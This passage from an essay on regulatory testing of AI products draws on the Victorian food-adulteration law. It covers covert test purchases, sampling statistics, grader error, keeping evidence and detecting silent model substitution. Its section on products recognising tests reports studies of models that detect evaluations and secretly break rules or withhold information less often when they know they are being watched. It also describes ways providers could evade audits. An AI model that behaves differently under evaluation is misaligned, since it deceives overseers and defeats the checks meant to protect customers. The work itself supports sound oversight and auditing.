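AI products can also treat regular customers differently, even when nobody intends to cheat them. Many chatbots remember earlier conversations and adjust their answers to the user. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. Like the stranger at the butter counter, an officer who opens a new account and asks only one question may not get what a regular customer gets.

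To see what regular customers get, an officer would need accounts with some history. The equivalent of buying tea and bacon is to spend a few weeks asking for recipes and help with emails before asking the test question. Software could do most of this, so it should cost much less than Burrell's visits. But an AI company can see far more than a grocer could. It may have the customer's phone number, payment card and internet address, and it can compare thousands of accounts to find those that behave alike.

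Officers could also test how a product treats children, something the Islington inspectors found difficult. In 2025 researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. An adult can hold such a conversation and describe it in court, so no child has to give evidence.

An officer testing an AI product would find it harder to buy only small quantities. Measuring a failure rate takes many questions, and asking a thousand maths questions in an afternoon would look at least as odd as placing a large order for a drug. The officer would have to spread the questions over many accounts and several days, and the company might update the product in that time.

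### Three kinds of access

Besides using an ordinary account, a tester can usually send requests to the model through the developer's programming interface, or API, which is designed for other companies' software. A regulator with legal powers might also obtain privileged access to things customers never see, such as the company's records, the source code or the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine its answers).

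| Access | What the officer tests | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The finished product | What customers receive | The cause of a failure, or which model gave the answer |
| API | The model, with instructions that the officer supplies | Whether the model itself has the fault | How a particular product behaves with its own instructions and filters |
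| Privileged access | The model's internals and the company's records | Causes, hidden switches and past failures with real customers | Whether customers are getting the same system, unless someone checks |

For a prosecution like those of 1875, the ordinary account matters most, because the offence lies in what the customer received. Testing through the API is more like using the power to sample milk on delivery. Suppose a homework tutor gets fractions wrong. If the developer's model makes the same mistakes through the API, the fault was probably in the model before the deployer bought it. If the model gets the fractions right, the tester would suspect the deployer's instructions or a cheaper model that the deployer has substituted.

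With privileged access, an inspector could learn from a company's logs how many real pupils received wrong answers, which no number of test purchases can establish directly. But the company knows that it is being inspected and, unless the inspector controls the equipment, chooses which system the inspector sees. The inspector can then use an ordinary account to check whether that system is much better than the one that answers customers.

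### Whether testers are allowed to test

Unlike a Victorian shopkeeper, who could not make customers promise not to analyse his coffee, an AI company can restrict testing through its terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, have forbidden users to extract answers automatically or to bypass its protective measures. A company may have good reasons for such rules, such as stopping competitors and criminals, but the rules also allow it to close the account of anyone who tests its product thoroughly.

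*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers for good-faith work that follows agreed disclosure rules. Companies would also promise not to suspend the accounts of people doing such research, with independent review of who qualifies. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. These promises would help academics and journalists but would be less useful to an officer, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and a tester who has to register with the company in advance can no longer pass as an ordinary customer. An officer would need a right to test that overrides the contract.

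European Union law already provides much of this power. The 2019 market surveillance regulation requires member states to let their authorities acquire product samples, "including under a cover identity", and inspect and reverse-engineer them to find evidence (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024). Authorities may use the results in any form as evidence in their investigations, but a member state can require them to apply to a court before using the power.

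The AI Act extends this power to AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, a "product" in the 2019 regulation includes every AI system that the Act covers, and authorities may take samples remotely. An official can therefore open an account under an assumed name without leaving the office. For high-risk systems, such as AI used to decide who gets credit or a school place, authorities can also see the documentation and training data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other methods have proved insufficient.

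European officers often lack a standard to test against. They can use a cover identity only to look for breaches of the law, and for a bank's customer-service chatbot, the AI Act mainly requires that customers know they are talking to a machine. If the chatbot misstates an overdraft charge, it breaches no limit set by the Act.

The European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind the big chatbots. Its AI Office can evaluate a model when other information is insufficient or to investigate serious risks, according to its *Article 92* page. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission may request, including the model's weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluation, which would hide the questions. The company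 would still know about the test, because the request for access must state its purpose and reasons.

In Britain, testing an AI product can itself be a crime. A food inspector could legally buy watered milk, but a tester who gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material has created an illegal image. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that the law blocked companies from such tests or exposed them to significant legal risk. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, lets ministers create a defence for testers they authorise. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

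In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute expects ministers to authorise a small number of organisations, such as developers and charities, to carry out tests under strict conditions. The defence protects these testers from prosecution. It does not oblige a company to serve them, so it has no equivalent of section 17 of the 1875 Act.

### Two tests from outside

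The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots shortly before the general election of October 2025. It gave them the views of invented voters, asked which party to vote for, and compared the advice with that of established online voting guides. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. Some smaller parties almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched their positions exactly.

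This design is strong because the authority knew what a good answer would look like before it asked, but real voters may not set out their views so neatly. The authority warned voters not to rely on the chatbots and called on the companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice.

In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? published a test closer to section 12, though a private body ran it rather than a single customer. It asked six AI tools 40 questions on subjects such as money, law and travel, and its experts marked the answers. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. The scores also covered qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so they are not failure rates.

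One question, about how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, contained a deliberate mistake, since the limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not point out the mistake, and a customer who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules. An officer could use the same question as a formal test, because savers do make this mistake and the correct figure is not in dispute.

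### When the product recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. Volkswagen fitted them with software that detected the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by driving ordinary cars with portable measuring equipment.

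An AI company could write a similar switch, but a model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. If shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models distinguishing tests from real use had become more common.

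It matters whether a model can recognise a test, because there is evidence that recognition changes its behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, studied whether models would secretly break rules or withhold information. The models did so less often when the researchers raised their awareness of being tested, and more often when the researchers lowered it.

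The risk that a product will behave differently for an inspector is greatest with behaviour the model can vary, such as flattering the user or pushing an expensive product. A tutor that cannot do fractions will still get them wrong when it detects an inspector, unless the company sends questions that look like tests to a better model.

Covert sampling works quite well against a company that looks for inspectors, because if an officer's account and questions look like any customer's, the company can protect itself only by treating every customer well. It works less well against a model that reacts to the content of a request, because questions copied from a published benchmark are easy to recognise. The dairy trade had a similar problem. Atkins notes that officers sent milk to the analyst only if it failed a quick density test, and that sellers could adjust watered milk to pass it. Officers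 testing AI products would do better to write fresh questions based on what real customers ask, and to change them often.

Realistic tests are hardest to design for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as moving money or managing a customer's email. An officer can ask an AI tutor a real question at no risk to anyone, but a realistic test of whether an agent will misuse a bank account requires giving it access to one. Using a real account puts somebody's money at risk, while a simulated account may contain clues that let the agent detect the test.

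## How many samples are enough when answers vary

A Victorian inspector could bring a case over a single tin of coffee because the offence was the sale of that tin. If the analyst found unlabelled chicory in it, the court did not have to ask about the grocer's other tins.

If the law sets a limit on an AI product's failure rate, one wrong answer proves very little. Suppose the law allows an AI maths tutor to get up to 1% of questions wrong, and a tutor gets exactly 1% wrong. An officer will see at least one wrong answer about 10% of the time when asking 10 questions, and 63% of the time when asking 100. A tutor that gets 5% of questions wrong will still answer all 10 correctly 60% of the time. Milk analysts had a milder version of this problem, since genuine milk varied from cow to cow.

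### A share of what?

A failure rate must be defined for a population of uses, meaning all the requests it covers. For the tutor, this might be every maths question that pupils aged 11 to 16 send it in a school term. An officer usually can't see those requests and has to draw questions from an available collection, which statisticians call the sampling frame. If the frame differs from the population, even a huge sample can give the wrong rate. For instance, a tutor may do better on exam questions than on pupils' messages because exam questions are more neatly worded.

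The best sampling frame is the seller's own record of what customers asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each and had a newer model write a replacement. Automatic graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with what happened after release. But this frame left out business customers, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

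An outsider can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these conversations, their estimates differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent records. The WildChat estimates are good enough to pick out products for a closer look, but too rough for a prosecution. With an error of that size, an estimate of 2% could mean a true rate of 0.8% or 4.9%, so it wouldn't show whether a product had exceeded a limit of 1%.

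A regulator could avoid much of this argument by specifying in the standard which set of questions the sample is drawn from. The limit would then apply to questions drawn at random from the regulator's own bank, and the seller could not object that real pupils ask something else. The regulator would have to keep the bank large, secret and up to date, or companies would train their products on it.

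The law must also define which answers count. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

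The rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all the questions. A seller would rather quote the 5% and a prosecutor the 11%. Artificial Analysis (2026) had just removed the questions that had become too easy, so neither figure measures how often the model would guess wrongly on ordinary customers' questions. A product can lower its guessing rate by declining to answer more often, so the regulator would have to decide whether "I don't know" counts as a failure.

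### Random samples and targeted searches

In a simple random sample, every use in the sampling frame has the same chance of selection, and the share of bad answers estimates the failure rate. A tester doing a targeted search instead tries whatever seems most likely to go wrong. This can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't show how often customers encounter it.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that passing a set of chosen tests does not certify a product, although finding a failure does prove a weakness. Such sets often contain only 10 to 50 cases.

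The OpenAI researchers compared a random sample of conversations with a targeted test, made up of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They considered types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. They correctly predicted whether the content would become more or less common 92% of the time using the random sample, but only 54% of the time using the targeted prompts, which is slightly better than chance.

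Targeted searching is the right method for outputs that the law bans outright, where one example may be enough. It is also good for finding a fault that affects only one kind of question. Suppose an officer suspects that the tutor is bad at negative fractions, draws 20 new questions on that topic at random and gets 4 wrong answers. If the tutor's failure rate on the topic were 1%, 4 or more wrong answers would occur about 4 times in 100,000. Even if the officer had tested 50 topics, the chance of such a result on at least one of them would be about 0.2%. The 20 questions have to be new because questions that have already produced wrong answers can't also serve as the proof.

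An officer can combine the two methods by dividing the frame into groups, sampling some groups more heavily, and then weighting each group's failure rate by its share of ordinary use. Suppose fractions make up 10% of pupils' questions, and the officer asks 500 questions about fractions and 500 about everything else. The tutor gets 20 of the first set wrong (4%) and 3 of the second (0.6%). The raw total is 23 wrong in 1,000, or 2.3%, but the estimate for ordinary use is 10% of 4% plus 90% of 0.6%, which is 0.94%. Without the weighting, the officer would report the tutor as over the limit when its estimated failure rate was within it.

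*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same idea to answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. The estimates remain valid even when that confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

### What a clean test proves

If a product's failure rate is p, the chance that it answers n independent questions acceptably is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a product that fails once in 1,000 uses, this comes to 10% for 100 questions, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000.

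A small sample is enough to detect a frequent fault. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a paper on checking whether staff understand research done by AI, calculates that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work is bad. At a failure rate of 1%, the same chance requires 459 samples, and at 0.1% it requires 4,603.

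The same formula can also put an upper limit on the failure rate when the officer finds no failures. If n questions produce none, the 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by n, which is the highest failure rate that would still give such a clean result 5% of the time. After 300 clean answers the officer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, and after 1,000 that it is below 0.3%. Showing that a chatbot gives fewer than 1 bad answer in 1,000, as AILuminate's top grade requires, would take about 3,000 answers with no bad ones.

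This method can't reliably detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including such a failure, yet a product with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten of them daily.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) suggests a partial solution, which is to estimate how likely each test question is to draw out the bad behaviour and then extrapolate from the riskiest questions. The forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as the researchers had tested. A regulator might use such a forecast to decide whether to investigate, but it would be odd to convict a company of a failure that nobody had yet seen.

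An officer may also want to know whether the test has missed any kinds of fault. A classic estimate of the chance that the next answer contains a new kind, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. If 1,000 answers contain 12 kinds of fault and 4 of them appear only once, the chance is about 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often the tester checks it. The bound is designed for developers deciding when to release a product, but an officer could use it to decide when to move on to the next product.

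### When to bring a charge

Suppose the tutor has a legal limit of 1% wrong answers, and an officer asks it 1,000 random questions. A tutor exactly at the limit will get 10 wrong on average, but the number will vary from test to test. If the officer charged every seller whose product got 11 or more wrong, the seller of a tutor at the limit would face a charge 42% of the time.

A fairer rule is to charge the seller only if the product gives 22 or more wrong answers. The table compares this rule with a lower threshold and a larger test.

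| True failure rate | 1,000 questions, charge at 22 | 1,000 questions, charge at 16 | 5,000 questions, charge at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the limit) | 0.07% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.5% | 5% | 43% | About half |
| 2% | 35% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 3% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With the threshold at 22, a seller whose product fails at exactly the permitted rate faces a charge less than once in 1,000 tests, and a seller at three times that rate almost always faces one. But a seller at twice the permitted rate avoids a charge nearly two times in three. Lowering the threshold to 16 would bring charges against most of these sellers, but also against 1 in 20 sellers at exactly the permitted rate.

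That becomes harder to tolerate when an authority tests a whole market. Suppose it tests 1,000 tutors, of which 990 are exactly at the limit and 10 fail at 3%. Charging at 16 would bring about 48 lawful sellers to court along with the 10 guilty ones, while charging at 22 would bring 9 or 10 guilty sellers and probably no lawful ones. Most real products would presumably be some way below the limit, so 48 is a worst case, but a low threshold could still bring many innocent companies to court.

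Asking 5,000 questions solves most of the problem. Software can send the extra questions cheaply, but somebody has to mark the answers, and a larger test is harder to hide from the seller. An authority could start with 1,000 questions and run the larger test only on products with suspicious results.

Two honestly run tests of the same product can give different results. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, notes that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published scores of rival models do. If the officer finds 22 wrong answers from a tutor whose true error rate is 2%, a seller who repeats the test with new questions from the same frame has nearly a two-thirds chance of finding fewer.

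If the seller finds 17 wrong answers, that does not refute the officer's result. The court should add the tests together, which gives 39 wrong answers in 2,000. A tutor at the limit would produce that many only about once in 10,000 times, so the seller's test strengthens the case against the tutor.

### Ten versions of one question

These calculations assume that each answer is independent of the others. An officer could easily break this assumption by writing 100 questions and having software produce ten versions of each with different names and numbers. If the tutor can't do a particular kind of sum, it may get all ten versions wrong.

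In the extreme case, the tutor gets all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, so the officer has in effect asked only 100 questions. Failing three of them produces 30 wrong answers, which is more than the 22 needed for a charge. For a tutor at the limit, the chance of a charge rises from 0.07% to about 8%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for this grouping tripled the margin of error, so each answer was worth about a ninth of an independent one. For a maths test that repeated the same questions in several languages, the margin nearly doubled. An officer's report should therefore state the number of separate question groups as well as the number of answers.

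Repeating a question helps a little, because it averages out the randomness in the product's answers, but the officer learns nothing about other questions. In an example from Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking 100 questions ten times each gives about as precise an estimate as asking 250 different questions once each.

Repetition is useful for a different purpose, checking whether a product is consistent. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

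Those figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, because the researchers built the test from prompts on which at least one model had already failed. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers also involved visual perception, which matters little for a product that handles only text. But inconsistency is a problem for a product like a bank's chatbot, where thousands of customers may ask the same question about overdraft charges. If the chatbot gets that question wrong 3% of the time, an officer who asks once will probably get the right answer, and would have to ask about 100 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. For a few important questions like this, a regulator could set a separate limit and have officers ask each one many times.

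### When software marks the answers

Marking 5,000 answers by hand is slow, so testers often use another language model to grade them. When failures are rare, even a good grader's mistakes can make the results unreliable.

Suppose the tutor gives 10 bad answers in 1,000, which is exactly the limit. The grader catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. It will flag about 9 of the 10 bad answers and about 20 of the 990 good ones, or about 29 in total. The threshold for a charge is 22, so an officer who relied on the grader would charge this lawful seller more than 90% of the time.

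*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a correction that dates from 1978. Applied to failures, it subtracts the grader's false-flag rate from the share of answers flagged, then divides the result by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. Here that gives (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 1%, the true failure rate.

The correction works only if the tester knows the grader's error rates, and when failures are rare, the tester must know them very precisely. If the false-flag rate were really 2.5%, the same 29 flags would imply a failure rate of 0.4%, and if it were 1.5%, they would imply 1.6%. To measure the false-flag rate to within half a percentage point, people would have to mark about 3,000 good answers, three times as many as the whole test contains. A regulator also can't count on finding a perfect grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge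 Estimation* (2026) notes that graders remain inaccurate even with better instructions or training to match human marks.

For a prosecution, it would be simpler to use the grader as a filter and have a qualified person check every answer it flags. In the example, the person would read 29 answers, reject the 20 false flags and confirm 9 failures. The grader would still miss some bad answers, which helps the seller. With 1,000 questions and a threshold of 22, the seller of a tutor that fails 3% of the time would have an 86% chance of facing a charge, instead of 95%. An officer could check a random sample of the unflagged answers to see whether the grader was missing many more bad answers than expected.

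### Testing the same product again

A rule that is fair for one test can become unfair if officers apply it every week. With a threshold of 16 in 1,000, a tutor that stayed exactly at the limit would have about a 92% chance of failing at least one of 52 weekly tests. With a threshold of 22, the chance would be about 3%.

The same thing can happen within a single test if an officer keeps checking the running total and stops as soon as it looks bad, because each look raises the chance of accusing a lawful seller. Fixing the number of questions in advance avoids this, but it wastes effort when a product is plainly terrible.

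Zhou and colleagues use a more flexible method that treats the test as a series of bets. The officer starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on each answer at odds that would be fair if the product were exactly at the limit. If the limit is a 1% failure rate and the officer suspects the true rate is 3%, the officer could multiply the money by 3 after each wrong answer (0.03 ÷ 0.01) and by about 0.98 after each right one (0.97 ÷ 0.99).

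If the product is within the limit, these bets do not make money on average, and the chance that the £1 ever grows to £1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however often the officer checks the total. The officer can therefore bring a charge as soon as it reaches £1,000. For a tutor with a true failure rate of 3%, this would take roughly 550 questions on average.

None of these methods helps much if the product changes during the test. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between successive models, although OpenAI had meanwhile also changed the models' instructions. On the Artificial Analysis test, the guessing rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra in October to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An officer who had tested the earlier model could not assume the result held for the later one.

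A combined total can also hide a bad period. Suppose an officer sends the tutor 200 questions a week for five weeks. The tutor gets 3% wrong in the first two weeks and 0.5% wrong after the company updates it. The officer should expect about 15 wrong answers in total, well short of 22, even though pupils spent two weeks with a tutor whose error rate was three times the legal limit. The officer could reduce this risk by asking all 1,000 questions in one day, but the company would then be more likely to notice the test.

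## Keeping the evidence when the product changes

An officer who tests an AI product in March may not get to court until September, and the company may have replaced the product by then. Food posed a similar problem because grocers sold out and milk went sour, so the 1875 Act required the officer to keep part of what he had bought.

### The three sealed parts

Under section 14, the officer had to offer the three-way division between seller, analyst and officer as soon as the sale was complete. The timing protected both sides. The seller could have handed over better food if the officer had announced the test before the sale, or claimed that somebody had tampered with the sample if the officer had waited a week.

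A seller could not block a prosecution by declining the offer. In that case, under section 15 as given in the Irish Statute Book, the analyst divided the sample in two and sealed one part for the officer to produce in court.

Section 21 let the analyst's certificate stand as evidence unless the seller called the analyst as a witness, so forging a certificate carried a penalty of up to two years in prison with hard labour. Under section 22, either side could ask for the food to be sent to the referee at Somerset House, and the magistrates decided whether to send it and who would pay. Braybrook notes in *The Government Chemist* (2025) that the 1874 select committee had proposed this referee.

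The public analysts' society disliked the arrangement from the start. The referees disagreed with the analysts in a quarter of cases, but only disputed samples went to Somerset House, so this does not mean that a quarter of all certificates were wrong. Atkins traces the conflict to the allowances that the referees made for thin but genuine milk. F. J. Lloyd, a chemist who advised two dairy trade bodies, told a select committee in 1896 that the referees' low standards had caused "the enormous amount of adulteration at present in the country". His evidence is more convincing because his clients had no interest in exaggerating the problem.

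Testing a retained sample can show what is in the milk, but not what the limit should be. A referee for AI products would therefore have to use the same limit and marking method as the officers.

### The referee today

The Government Chemist, whose laboratory took on the role in 1875, is still the referee for food. According to the Government Chemist's guidance, officers must still take three samples, and the food's owner, the authority or a court can send the last one for a second analysis. The usual fee is £250 plus VAT, typically 5% of the real cost, so the real cost is about £5,000. Public money covers most of the rest. In a typical case the chemists analyse the sample three times on each of three days, alongside material that contains a known amount of the substance in dispute.

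The Government Chemist (2025) describes six cases from 2024. In one, a business disputed a finding of the pesticide acephate in frozen okra that officials were holding at the border. The referee found 0.021 milligrams per kilogram, with a margin of error from 0.013 to 0.030. The legal limit was 0.01, so the okra failed even at the bottom of the range.

In another case, an official laboratory reported 0.08 milligrams per kilogram of a different pesticide in passion fruit. Before the referee's portion arrived, the laboratory found a mistake in its calculation and changed the result to "not detected". Official testers make mistakes, so sellers need some way to challenge them.

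The three-part rule has an exception that is relevant to AI. SCPHA's *Retesting Failed Laboratory Samples*, guidance from the port health authority at Felixstowe, describes the usual division but excludes samples for microbiological analysis. This is probably because bacteria multiply or die in storage, so a later test would not show what was in the food when it arrived. An AI product is more like a microbiological sample than a tin of coffee.

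### What a transcript leaves out

The seller's expert can check the officer's marking against a copy of the officer's conversation with an AI maths tutor, and may find that the officer marked a correct answer as wrong. But the expert cannot use the copy to find out how the tutor would have answered other questions.

In the grocer's shop, the officer took away two of the three parts of the sample. With an AI product, the seller may instead be the one who still has the version that the officer tested. The company can then repeat the test in private and tell the court about it only if the result helps its case.

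Repeating the same questions would not produce exactly the same answers, even with the right version. Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness in a model's answers, which a tester can often turn off. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the calculations also vary slightly, because a machine processes several customers' requests together and the next request may go to a different machine. A tester cannot turn off this second kind of variation.

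A referee should therefore check the error rate rather than try to reproduce a particular wrong answer. If the tutor got 3% of questions wrong in March, the same version should get about 3% of a fresh set wrong in September. The referee can make that comparison only if somebody has kept the version.

### Substitutes for the retained part

The cheapest substitute is a signed and time-stamped log. The company would sign each answer with a digital signature that only it can produce. The officer's software would convert the whole conversation into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and lodge the hash with an independent body the same day. The log would prove what the product answered and when, but not which model produced the answer.

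*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by who could have falsified it. An AI system's own account of what it did gets the lowest grade, and logs the company controls are one step better. Records whose hashes an outside witness holds come next, because nobody can secretly change them afterwards. Records made inside secure hardware get the top grade, because the hardware prevents the company from inventing them.

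They also warn that a genuine record can be incomplete. One firm that monitored 3,413 web addresses found 74 responses that were exactly the size at which its software stopped reading. The hashes were valid but may have covered only part of each page. An officer's log would also be incomplete if it left out a pupil's earlier messages, which can affect the tutor's answer.

A log is more useful if it records the version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine used version names of some kind, but only five documented a name that stays attached to one fixed version. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. Seven of the nine also ran a chatbot for the public, and none disclosed which dated version it used. An officer testing one of these chatbots through an ordinary account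 would therefore not know which version to record on the certificate.

The law could require every answer to carry an identifier for the whole product, including its instructions and filters. This would cost very little. But an identifier is only a claim by the company, and none of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to check it. Food labels posed a similar problem, and section 27 of the 1875 Act made it an offence to wilfully give a label that falsely described the food.

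A duty to keep old versions runnable would let the referee put new questions to them. Replicate, a firm that hosts AI models, already identifies each version by a hash and keeps old ones available, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Running an old version costs more than storing it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running it requires expensive machines, but only for the hours that the referee needs them.

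If a product searches the web, the company would have to keep copies of the web pages as well as the model, because the product may give a different answer once the pages change. Some faults are not in the stored files. In 2025 errors in Anthropic's computing systems degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). At their peak, the errors affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A stored copy of that model, run later on a system without those errors, would not have shown the fault.

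The duty would also have to cover the developer and the deployer, because a small company that sells a tutor can save its own instructions and filters but not a model it only rents.

A dishonest company could store a better version than the one it sold. To prevent this, the law could require it to deposit the model's weights with the referee, who would hold the nearest equivalent of the third jar of coffee. The main drawback is the security risk, because the weights are among a company's most valuable property and a laboratory that held several companies' weights would attract thieves and foreign spies.

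It would be safer to deposit only a hash of the files and leave the files with the company. If the company later produced different files, the hash would not match. This is like leaving the third jar in the grocer's cupboard with the inspector's seal on it. Depositing either the files or the hash proves which version the company registered, but not that customers received answers from that version.

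Cryptography can close that gap. The zkLLM method, published in 2024, produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. Chauvin and colleagues report that each proof took several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. At five minutes each, proofs for a test of 1,000 questions would take about 83 hours if run one after another. TOPLOC, a method from 2025, needs much less computation. Both methods work only if the company cooperates, so a law would have to require it to.

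For most products, signed logs, a deposited hash and a duty to keep the version runnable would probably be enough. Proof for every answer would be justified only if a regulator had reason to suspect that a company was registering one model and selling another.

### Detecting a silent change

An outsider can also look for changes without the company's help. In an early example, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used thousands of requests to give the same sets of questions to different versions of ChatGPT. The versions were openly different, so the study did not have to detect secret updates.

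In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the tester sends the same prompts to two services, or to one service at two different times, and collects many answers. A statistical test then shows whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Since then, researchers have made detection much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking* describes a method for services that report how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. The tester sends the letter "x" several times, averages the probabilities for the start of the reply, and compares them with earlier averages. In a trial on 290 altered versions of five small models, the method scored 0.92 at telling them from the originals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Model equality testing scored 0.67. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 instead of $146.

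The same researchers then monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Most of the 37 are unconfirmed. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. Almost all of the 37 affected openly published models that other firms were hosting, and none affected the 19 OpenAI services monitored. The method also has limited reach, because only 23% of the services the researchers could contact through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, reported the probabilities.

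The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the words of the reply. It looks for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. Even a small change to the model breaks the tie, so a prompt that used to produce both words starts to produce only one. The method scored 0.9 for $2.20 a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 services, it found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting firm Together AI, which had replaced one model with an entirely different one.

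*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that runs such checks continuously and publishes a record of the changes it detects. A regulator could use a record like this to show that a tutor's model stayed the same during the week of a test, but not to judge whether a change made the product better or worse. The most sensitive methods also depend on settings that a tester can control through an API but usually not through an ordinary account, so they could miss a change to the deployer's added instructions.

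### Detecting a cheaper substitute

A company that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examine several ways to avoid detection. For example, a company can recognise standard test questions and answer them with the advertised model, or it can randomly send so few requests to the cheaper model that its answers don't stand out.

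*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) responded with a test whose prompts resemble ordinary customers' requests. But honest providers also adjust a model's randomness and instructions, so a test strict enough to detect a few substituted answers may flag those providers too.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely that model would be to write each answer the provider returned. An honest provider's settings shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for any common shift, then counts the answers whose scores are still unusual.

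The researchers simulated providers that replaced 10% of answers, and allowed the method 200 requests. In 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, it caught the substitution at least 69% of the time. It almost always caught a substitute from a different company. The previous release of the same model was much harder to catch. The method detected it between 0% and 69% of the time, depending on the settings and on who was running the model. Under the same conditions, the rank-based test and model equality testing caught none of the main substitutions used to compare the methods.

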